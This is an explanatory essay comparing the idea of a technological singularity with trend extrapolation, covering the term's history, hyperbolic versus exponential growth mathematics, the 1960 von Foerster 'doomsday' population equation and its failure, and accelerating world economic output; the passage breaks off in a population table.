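# The singularity as a way to think about long-run change, compared with economic and technological trends

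## What a singularity and a trend each say about the future

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which growth or machine intelligence accelerates uncontrollably and history is no longer a guide to what comes next. The idea dates from the 1950s, and mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers have all contributed to it. The main alternative is simpler: measure something over many years, such as economic output, population or the price of a computation, fit a curve to the measurements, and extend the curve.

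The singularity and the trend are two ways of describing change, and each determines what people measure, expect and plan for. Someone who expects a singularity looks for signs of an approaching break and worries about what comes after it. People who extend trends expect change in the coming decades to follow curves that are already visible, though it may be very fast.

### How the word entered the subject

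The term "singularity" comes from Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of von Neumann, who did early work on game theory and the theory of computing and died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's paraphrase. It gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines.

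On the next page, Ulam says that von Neumann knew ancient history in astonishing detail and formed views of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first known, and a singularity is a point where the extension can fail. The memoir therefore contains both the idea of extending a trend and the idea of a singularity. The method had a mixed record. Ulam thought most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct, but the new calamity that von Neumann considered extremely likely soon afterwards did not happen.

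The statistician I. J. Good brought machine intelligence into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. This was his answer to people who saw no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a person, since human brains are easier to produce the usual way. Much depends on his guess about how much extra intelligence extra effort would produce.

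The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes the passage: once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain itself. The first three depend largely on hardware. Hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and Vinge relied mainly on that trend to date one of the best-known predictions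 of a break in history. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicts a singularity around 2045. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that progress compounds because each stage of an evolving technology supplies better methods for building the next. By July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, had said that "we are now in the singularity" and had also described the change as "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. Altman was describing a smooth curve, whereas Vinge had meant an abrupt change that was impossible to see past.

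### Four claims under one word

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) looked for what accounts of the singularity have in common. They found disagreement about the cause, the timescale, and even whether a singularity is an event or a period, and they conceded that this cast doubt on whether the notion is coherent. Two elements did recur: acceleration in some quantity, and a discontinuity or turning point in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad splits the first element in two, which makes the definition easier to work with. His version has three parts: a specified quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a break in history. A later definition, by Eden (2016) in *The Technological Singularity*, also requires superintelligence, which would exclude runaway economic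 growth that involved no superhuman minds.

The definition doesn't explain why accelerating growth would cause a break. Eden and colleagues reconstruct the argument that advocates give. Advocates argue that technological progress has long been accelerating and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades. If it does, they say, the achievements will be great enough to transform bodies, minds, societies and economies, so the transformation is likely. Some critics reject the premise that acceleration will last. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, holds that progress which seems to be accelerating always levels off. Others doubt that even sustained acceleration would have such large consequences, and some of them see the singularity as a religious story told in technical terms. But the argument is an extrapolation, so anyone who relies on it is treating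 the future as the continuation of a trend until the break occurs.

What sort of acceleration, and what sort of break? Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of the term from the literature and noted that Vinge's 1993 essay alone uses several of them. Most of the dispute concerns four claims:

- Growth that reaches infinity. Some quantity follows a formula whose value becomes infinite on a finite date. Sandberg lists this as "infinite progress" and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible.
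- Progress that feeds on itself. Better technology speeds up the making of better technology, or smarter systems make themselves smarter still, as in Good's explosion.
- A sudden jump. Things shift quickly into a new order, well off the line that earlier history had traced. The nearest item in Sandberg's list is the "phase transition", a term from physics for changes like water turning to ice.
- A future that nobody can foresee. Past some "prediction horizon", present knowledge gives no purchase on events.

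One of the nine usages nearly reverses the word's usual meaning. A few authors use "singularity" for the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

A person can hold any of the four claims and reject the others. A savings account earns interest on its interest, so its growth feeds on itself, but the balance never jumps or becomes infinite. Someone can fit a formula with an infinity in it to old population figures without a theory of what drives the growth. Vinge's claim of a horizon depends on minds that surpass human ones, and it would hold even if those minds took a century to arrive.

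Sandberg also formalises a case, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people experience a jump although nothing accelerates. Suppose machine ability starts far below the human level and rises by the same amount every year, as *a* + *bt*. People notice small differences near their own level but hardly notice differences far below it, so their impression of the machines might grow like e^(*a* + *bt*). The machines would seem equally incapable for years, then appear to improve suddenly as they passed through the narrow range of human ability. Widespread astonishment at a technology is therefore poor evidence that the technology itself jumped.

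Claims about the singularity can also conflict with each other. Eden and colleagues attribute to Kurzweil both the view that nobody can predict or understand events beyond a singularity and a fairly detailed picture of posthumans who have conquered ageing, disease and death. It is hard to hold both strictly. Sandberg complains more generally that writers conflate developments that may well happen together but need not. Evidence for one claim therefore does not automatically support related claims. For example, proof that AI now speeds up AI research would support the claim that progress feeds on itself, but it would not show whether progress will jump or whether anyone can predict what happens after a jump.

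### Why some who expect it avoid the word

Thorstad counts Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) among the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion, but Bostrom deliberately avoids the word "singularity". He writes that people have used it confusedly and in many different senses, and that it has gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Because most of these senses and connotations are irrelevant to the book's argument, he uses "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence" instead.

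In the same passage, Bostrom says the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously need not rest on fitting curves or extrapolating past economic growth. Evidence from economic history, such as whether world output is accelerating, would therefore do little to strengthen or weaken that case.

Yudkowsky gives similar advice ("forget the word") and separates the prospect of smarter-than-human minds from Moore's law, the observed doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. His organisation, once the Singularity Institute, is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* makes the more technical objection that scientists already use the word for a point where a function is undefined, as 1/*x* is at zero. Sandberg reports that readers therefore assume the claim involves a mathematical infinity and dismiss it as unphysical.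 Eden and colleagues, however, trace the word mainly to black holes and the horizon that hides their interiors.

### Growth rates, doubling times and steep trends

The trend frame requires only growth rates and doubling times. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given period, usually a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. A town of 10,000 people that grows by 2 percent a year adds 200 people in the first year and 204 in the second, because the 2 percent applies to the new total. It reaches 20,000 in about 35 years, or in just over ten if it grows by 7 percent a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good estimate of the doubling time. Growth at a constant percentage is called exponential growth, and its doubling time stays fixed.

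After each town has followed a perfectly steady trend for a century, the first has about 72,000 inhabitants and the second has more than eight million.

"Accelerating" growth has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Thorstad illustrates the difference with small numbers. Going from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 is constant relative growth, since the quantity doubles each time. Going from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3 is constant absolute growth, since the quantity gains one unit each time. An exponential curve accelerates only in the absolute sense, because its yearly additions get larger while its percentage growth rate stays the same. Growth accelerates in the relative sense when that rate rises and doubling times shrink, as in hyperbolic growth. A singularity hypothesis that predicts "accelerating growth" without saying which kind could be describing ordinary exponential growth.

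Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in machine intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, but only twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Thorstad considers even the faster case slow for something called an explosion, and most authors who model one assume growth faster than exponential.

A steady trend can still bring rapid change. Bostrom calculates that if the world economy merely kept up the pace of the previous fifty years, the world would be about 4.8 times richer by 2050 and about 34 times richer by 2100. That is a doubling roughly every seventeen years, and a person born at the start would hardly recognise the world at the end. A trend can also level off, since a forecaster may fit an S-curve with a built-in ceiling. Someone extending a trend expects the measured past to remain a guide to the future, within a stated margin of error,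 while someone forecasting a singularity expects that at some point it will not.

### Five tests of a useful frame

For a conference in Munich, Eden (2010) asked what exactly the singularity hypothesis claims, whether evidence could refute it, whether anything is accelerating and if so what, and whether the term "singularity" is appropriate. Questions like these, together with a planner's needs, reduce to five tests that apply to trend-following as much as to the singularity.

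1. Is there a named quantity?
2. Does the frame lead to predictions that could fail?
3. Have such predictions survived being checked?
4. Is there a stated point at which the frame stops applying?
5. Does it help anyone decide what to do?

Unlike computations per dollar, "human affairs, as we know them" is not a quantity. Intelligence is harder to classify. Eden and colleagues suggest that IQ and similar measures may become meaningless for superintelligent minds, which are the minds a singularity claim is about. Thorstad raises a similar problem about past growth, asking what "intelligence" could mean if the intelligence of artificial agents had really grown thirty-three-million-fold in fifty years, as has been asserted.

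Good and Vinge both made fairly testable predictions. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, and it did not. Vinge's prediction runs until 2030, and his 1993 essay also describes how it could fail. Hardware performance would level off early in the new century because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and a golden age would follow with powerful machines but no superhuman intelligence. A missed date does not refute the mechanism behind a prediction, but a prediction cannot be tested if its date is postponed whenever it gets close. Bostrom observed in 2014 that the expected arrival of human-level machines had been receding by one year per year since the 1940s. People who extrapolate trends can also avoid a real test by relying on a curve's fit to the data used to draw it, rather than checking it against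 later measurements.

A stated limit matters most for formulas that run to infinity. Some economists reject such models outright because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too quick, since a model can describe present growth accurately and still break down later, when forces it leaves out take over. That seems right, but anyone who uses the model should then explain where it breaks down. The same applies to ordinary exponential forecasts. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only as the cube of time. Growth at any fixed percentage rate would eventually exceed that.

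Whether a forecast is useful for decisions is a separate question from whether it is true. Good tried to estimate the value of the first ultraintelligent machine, starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, and added that "the sign is uncertain". A forecast of that kind gives funders a strong reason to take notice but little idea of what to fund. Even so, Thorstad credits the singularity hypothesis with helping to move charitable money from global health and development towards preventing catastrophe from self-improving AI.

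## Curves that reach infinity on a date, and the date that passed in 2026

Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time is called a finite-time singularity. It is the easiest of the four singularity claims to test because it comes with a formula and a date. In the best-known example, the formula for world population reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### Three curves that start alike

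Let *N* be the size of something that grows, such as a population, and let d*N*/d*t* be the amount it gains per year at a given moment. Three simple rules for that gain lead to very different futures:

- Exponential growth: d*N*/d*t* = *aN*. The percentage rate is always *a*.
- Hyperbolic growth: d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*k*), with *k* greater than zero. The percentage rate is *aN*^*k*, which rises as *N* rises.
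- Logistic growth, the S-curve: d*N*/d*t* = *aN*(1 − *N*/*M*), where *M* is a ceiling. The percentage rate starts close to *a* and falls to zero as *N* approaches *M*.

Each rule in the table starts with a quantity of 100 growing by 2 percent a year. The hyperbola has *k* = 1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
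| 10 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 25 | 165 | 200 | 162 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 213 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 248 |
| 50 | 272 | infinite | 252 |
| 100 | 739 | meaningless | 506 |
| 200 | 5,460 | meaningless | 904 |

After ten years the curves are too close to tell apart with rough data, but by year 40 the hyperbola is far above the other two. Its first doubling takes 25 years, its second 12.5 and its third 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 50 years, and the formula reaches infinity in year 50. After that it gives negative values, which are impossible for a population.

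A little algebra gives the date for any hyperbola. Divide both sides of the rule by *N*^(1+*k*), then add up the changes from year 0, when the size is *N*₀, to year *t*:

1/*N*₀^*k* − 1/*N*^*k* = *kat*

As *N* heads for infinity, the second term shrinks to zero, and this happens when *t* = 1/(*kaN*₀^*k*). But *aN*₀^*k* is just the percentage growth rate at the start. If *g* stands for that rate, the time left is

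*T* = 1/(*kg*)

With *k* = 1 and *g* = 0.02, the time left is 50 years, as in the table. With *k* = 0.1 it would be 500 years, and with *k* = 0 growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. A forecaster who trusts the rule needs only today's growth rate and *k* to calculate the date, but a modest error in *k* can move it by centuries.

### Why the "knee" of an exponential keeps moving

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks almost flat and then seems to turn sharply upwards. People often call this turn the "knee", and some take it as a sign that a singularity is close. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against this in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), on the grounds that an exponential has no special point. The position of the knee depends on how someone draws the chart, so a singularity read off the curve looks near from every date.

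If the top of the chart is always the latest value, the 2 percent curve stands at 37 percent of the chart's height fifty years before the right-hand edge and at 14 percent a hundred years before it, whether the chart ends in 1900, 2000 or 2100. Because e^(*a*(*t*+*s*)) = e^(*as*) × e^(*at*), moving *s* years along the curve only multiplies every value by a constant, and a new vertical scale cancels that constant. People in every period therefore see the same bend just behind them and the same steep climb ahead. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, the line is straight and has no bend.

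Kelly's argument fails for a true hyperbola, because its percentage growth rate rises however the curve is drawn. In the table, an observer in year 0 measures growth of 2 percent and calculates that 50 years are left. An observer in year 25 measures 4 percent and calculates that 25 years are left, so both expect infinity in year 50. If growth were exponential and both mistook it for a hyperbola, each would measure 2 percent and expect infinity 50 years from their own year. The predicted date would recede by a year every year, as Bostrom found that predictions of human-level machines had done.

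One test is whether the percentage growth rate has been rising. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, also recommends plotting 1/*N* instead of *N*, as physicists do for quantities that run to infinity. If *k* is 1, the points fall along a straight line that reaches zero on the date of the singularity. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, knew of no demographic paper with such a chart.

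### The doomsday equation

The most famous attempt to fit a hyperbola to history is *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), from the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. It began with a theory of why human population might not follow a logistic curve. Biologists had found that logistic curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes quite well, since crowding makes each animal or cell compete harder for resources. But people can communicate and form coalitions. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that, in the language of game theory, a population that communicates well enough stops being a crowd of rivals and becomes a single player with nature as its opponent. A larger coalition may play better, in which case the growth rate would rise with the number of people.

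To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to copy another. They then used the method of least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total of squared errors. The result was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a *k* of about 1.01 in the hyperbolic rule, so the growth rate rose almost exactly in proportion to the population. When *t* reaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the population is infinite. Von Foerster and colleagues named that date "doomsday".

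The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. The .87 in 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the margin is too wide for the exact day to be meaningful. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, explains that the exact day was a joke, chosen because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

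Von Foerster and colleagues wrote confidently about the approximate date. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also noted that they were extending their data by only 4 percent. That is true in years, since they were adding 69 years to two millennia, but over those 69 years the curve climbs from 2.7 billion people to infinity. Nearly all the growth it describes therefore lies in the part that nobody had observed.

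They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then thought the universe might be 24 billion years old. The paper's explanation is that assuming people communicate makes no sense so far back. That limit is reasonable, but the paper set no similar limit on the future, where the assumption of rising fertility and falling mortality could also fail.

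### The critics, and three good decades

Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* describes a 1961 letter to *Science* in which the demographer Ansley Coale wrote that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that Coale might ask a physicist for help with the equations.

Other demographers pointed out that the population could not double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. In 1962, Harold Dorn, a public health expert, predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Both criticisms appear in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reposts a news report from *Science*.

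The nine-month objection is correct, but it matters little until the very end. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so the doubling time falls to nine months only about a year and a half before doomsday, when there would already be some 120 billion people. The formula failed decades earlier and for a different reason, and Dorn was wrong about how quickly it would fail.

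The table compares the formula with the approximate number of people alive. The counts for 1960, 1987 and 2011 come from a booklet by Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), a religious environmental group. Keyfitz's *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977) described the total as just passing 4 billion. The 1997 figure comes from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997), the 2023 figure from Yakovenko's data, and the 2026 figure from DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

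| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For about thirty years the real population was larger than the formula predicted. *Papers on World Population*, by the systems scientist Umpleby, lists his 1987 contribution to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, roughly halfway between the formula's publication and its 2026 date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation became less accurate from around 1993. These judgements fit the table, which shows the lead gone by 1997.

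The population was ahead of the formula's schedule, which made the formula look better than it was. In 1975 the formula was about 10 percent too low, a larger miss than the typical 7 percent gap in the original fit. More importantly, the percentage growth rate had already started to fall. The dates on which the world reached each billion imply average growth of about 1.4 percent a year from 1930 to 1960, 2.1 percent from 1960 to 1974, 1.7 percent from 1974 to 1987 and 1.4 percent from 1987 to 2011. The formula implied rates of 2.1 percent around 1980 and 3.6 percent around 1999. Anyone tracking the growth rate could have seen by the late 1980s that the population was no longer following a hyperbola, several years before the total fell below the curve.

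The margin of error is too small to explain the formula's failure. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the end of the range, and everything else stays the same, the formula gives nearly 20 billion people for 2023.

### Why the population left the curve

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", which they did. The paper's other assumption held up much better, and DeGeurin credits von Foerster with correctly expecting that human ingenuity would keep most of the world fed. Population growth continued to improve technology, but better technology no longer led people to have more children.

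Yakovenko asks a different question, which is how long the hyperbola had ever been a good description. He fitted curves to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several periods:

- From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential and extremely slow, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years.
- From then until about 1700, growth gradually became faster than exponential. Extended forwards, the curve for this period reaches infinity in the year 3130.
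- From about 1700 to 2000, a much steeper curve fits, which extends to infinity in 2030.
- After 2000 the data fall clearly below that curve.

Fitting today's population estimates for the years up to 1700 as Yakovenko does gives a date of 3130, eleven centuries after the 1960 paper's doomsday. This counts against the claim about Charlemagne. Von Foerster and his colleagues were confident partly because they treated two thousand years as one process, but the growth that produced their date had been going on for less than three hundred years.

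Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His model has two quantities that feed each other. One is the population, and the other is what he calls fitness, a broad measure of knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Fitness raises the rate at which population grows, and population raises the rate at which fitness grows. Together the two equations reduce to a rule with an exponential term and a hyperbolic term:

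d*N*/d*t* = *N*/*T* + *N*²/*C*

*T* and *C* are constants. Growth is close to exponential while *N* is small, because the first term dominates, but as *N* becomes large the second term dominates and the curve rises toward infinity. Researchers have fitted similar curves to economic output. As evidence for the role of fossil fuels, Yakovenko shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. The fit is striking, but two quantities that accelerate together for three centuries would line up fairly well whichever one was driving the other.

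His date for the break is also somewhat late. With his own constants, the pure curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. The population must already have been well below the curve by then, as the falling growth rates suggest. The gap is hard to see on a chart of 1/*N* because the values for large populations are all close to zero.

To describe what happens near the date, Yakovenko changes the formula so that it can no longer reach infinity. In its simpler form the new version is

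*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

with *C* at 263 billion. Long before 2030 the 32 hardly matters, and the curve is almost the old hyperbola. Close to 2030 it keeps the bottom of the fraction from falling to zero. The population then peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030 and drops to 5.8 billion by 2062. Yakovenko's reason for expecting a cutoff of this size is that a hyperbola requires change on ever shorter timescales, and a population cannot keep speeding up once the timescale is as short as a human life. The shortest timescale in his fit is 64 years.

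The slowdown is in the data, but the fall after 2030 comes only from the formula, whose curve is nearly symmetrical around its peak. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a different cutoff, in which the population levels off and stays high. Yakovenko rejects it because it puts the fastest growth at the singularity date, whereas the fastest growth came decades before 2030. That is a fair objection to Kapitza's curve, but it doesn't show that the population will fall by almost a third in 32 years.

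The United Nations' 2024 report, as Yakovenko describes it, puts the population peak in the mid-2080s in its medium scenario, half a century later than his. He says his date is roughly compatible with the low scenarios and that the UN has been moving its own peak earlier. But in October 2026 DeGeurin cited UN data putting the population at about 8.3 billion, already above the maximum in Yakovenko's fit. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, so the comparison isn't decisive. Even so, his peak would have to come almost at once. Projecting births and deaths separately, as the UN does, also has an advantage because it can reflect a change in how many children people want before that change alters the total.

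### A forecast or a warning

Several people who knew von Foerster or have studied his papers think it is a mistake to treat the equation as a failed forecast. TIME's 1960 article *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" people would breed until they filled the universe. According to the article, he was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that any accelerating population would run into.

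*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) gives a fuller version. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who had von Foerster's help early in his career, discussed von Foerster's paper with him and reports that he meant it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for curbing population growth before the planet's limits did. Von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Rocha thinks von Foerster's larger point was that extrapolation fails in such systems because they adapt.

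The paper supports part of this. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional, with population approaching infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. The last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the suggestions then in circulation. It also mentions emigration into space, noting with regret that nobody could give the travellers a permit to return.

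But the paper does not predict that people would adapt without being pushed. It describes the control mechanism as extraordinarily difficult to establish, and predicts that the task will get harder as the gap between births and deaths widens. Birth rates later fell across much of the world, including in many countries that never taxed or forbade a third child. If von Foerster's deeper point was that human societies regulate themselves, he did not make it clear.

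In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) searched von Foerster's archive for evidence of whether he meant the paper as a joke, but could not fully settle the question. Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria, and he never said he was joking. He defended the paper in spirited letters to *Science*, then never wrote about demography again. In an early version, humanity would "choke" to death rather than be squeezed to death. *Science* once sent him a letter it planned to print, and he wrote a withering reply, learning only just before publication that the letter was a joke.

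MacEachern also found a letter to von Foerster from a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, who said women would soon solve overpopulation if the law let them decide how many children to have. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Her explanation of what drove population growth and what would slow it is closer to Cohen's in 2026 than anything in the equation.

The paper makes more sense as a warning, but reading it that way makes the equation almost impossible to test. If the population had exploded, the warning would have been right, and since it did not, one can say that people took heed. There is no evidence that the paper changed anyone's family size. The formula can still be tested as a forecast, and it was accurate to within about 10 percent for three decades before becoming useless.

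In *Science* that October, the economist Javier Birchenall called the prediction's failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's repost. Rocha's essay was a reply to Birchenall. MacEachern told Gibbs, whose article appeared on the predicted doomsday, that people remembered the paper and its mathematics because of the theatrical date. DeGeurin noted that dozens of countries were by then worried about too few births instead.

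Birchenall's lesson fits the evidence best. Yakovenko's results show how exceptional the circumstances were, with three centuries of fast growth at the end of a twelve-thousand-year record. A good fit to the past persuaded von Foerster and colleagues, but it could not show that those circumstances would last.

### Steady growth has limits too

Replacing the hyperbola with a plain exponential is often safe over a few decades, but an exponential also breaks down over a long enough period. Sandberg's example was a civilisation spreading through space, and the economist Kenneth Boulding made the same point about population in a passage that Quaker Earthcare Witness reprints.

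The forecaster Modis uses S-curves to argue against the singularity. He holds that growth in nature involves competition for something limited, so apparent acceleration always levels off, and an exponential is only the early part of a logistic curve whose ceiling is not yet visible. The two curves are easy to confuse because the ceiling has little effect early on. In the logistic rule the growth rate is *a*(1 − *N*/*M*), where *M* is the ceiling, so when *N* is 5 percent of *M*, growth is only 5 percent slower than it would be with no ceiling. In the earlier table, the exponential and logistic curves take about fifty years to separate by 7 percent, the typical error in the 1960 population data. By then the logistic curve has reached a quarter of its ceiling.

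Exponential growth so far doesn't rule out a ceiling, but people who expect one usually can't say where it is until growth has slowed noticeably. The logistic curve is hard to apply mechanically to world population. On that curve, percentage growth falls as numbers rise, but Yakovenko points out that for about five thousand years it rose with them. Willms therefore tried curves that accelerate like a hyperbola at first and then level off, and used them to estimate how many people the planet can carry. These curves have up to five adjustable constants, so a close fit to past data is easier to achieve and is weaker evidence for them.

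Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculated where steady growth would take the world economy in his essay *This Can't Go On* (2021). Growth of 2 percent a year, which most people would call ordinary, would multiply output by 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, over 8,200 years. People have been farming for longer than that. Karnofsky noted that our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

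Economic value can grow without using more matter. A better medicine may contain no more atoms than a worse one, and people may come to value experiences that need very little matter. That could raise the limit a lot, though better quality seems unlikely to yield several world economies per atom. Slower growth would only delay the problem, since at 1 percent a year output reaches the same multiple after about 16,300 years.

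Karnofsky concluded that growth at today's rate must be a brief episode in human history, whatever comes after it. His calculation doesn't show when the episode will end, and the number of atoms doesn't rule out another century of 2 percent growth.

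## Whether economic history has been speeding up

World population stopped growing hyperbolically decades ago, but gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, also depends on how much each person produces. If gross world product has been accelerating for thousands of years, a singularity in the sense of runaway growth would continue an old trend, and one could argue for it without mentioning intelligent machines.

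In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. His figures come from a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998).

| Doubling complete by | Years it took (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

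Growth clearly became much faster between the Middle Ages and the 1960s, and it has not become faster since. People disagree about whether growth accelerated smoothly from the beginning of farming, rose in a few steps with long stretches of constant growth between them, or changed only once, around the Industrial Revolution, and then stabilized.

Total output grew long before output per person rose much. The economist Charles Jones (1999) points out in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that the average standard of living rose very little for thousands of years, even though technology improved and the population became much larger. The world economy therefore grew before about 1800 mainly because there were more people. Estimates of ancient output are mostly estimates of ancient population, combined with an assumption about income.

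### One smooth acceleration

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that would make growth accelerate smoothly. An invention costs the same however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and all of its members benefit. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that better technology leads to more people, not higher income per person.

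In symbols, output is *Ap*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is the population. The exponent *α* is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Income per person is therefore *A*/*p*^(1−*α*). Suppose the population always grows until income is back at the subsistence level. Then *p*^(1−*α*) rises exactly in proportion to *A*, which means that the growth rate of technology equals (1 − *α*) times the growth rate of population. If each person adds to technology at a rate *g*, technology grows at the rate *gp*, and so

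growth rate of *p* = *gp* / (1 − *α*)

This is the hyperbolic rule with *k* = 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted almost the same rule in 1960, but Kremer derived his from assumptions about how economies work.

Kremer tested the rule on population estimates going back a million years. For each extra billion people, the population grew about half a percentage point faster per year, and a straight line through the origin fitted most of the record well. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had made faster technological progress, as the theory predicts.

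He did not expect the population to become infinite. In the fuller version of his model, population cannot keep up once technology advances quickly, so incomes rise. Richer people then have fewer children, and the acceleration ends.

The good overall fit conceals an uneven early record. The growth rates below follow from the population figures in Kremer's own table.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
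|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004% | 15,500 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.06% | 1,200 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 570 |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 1,560 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 730 |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% | 120 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 | 0.87% | 80 |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 | 1.88% | 37 |

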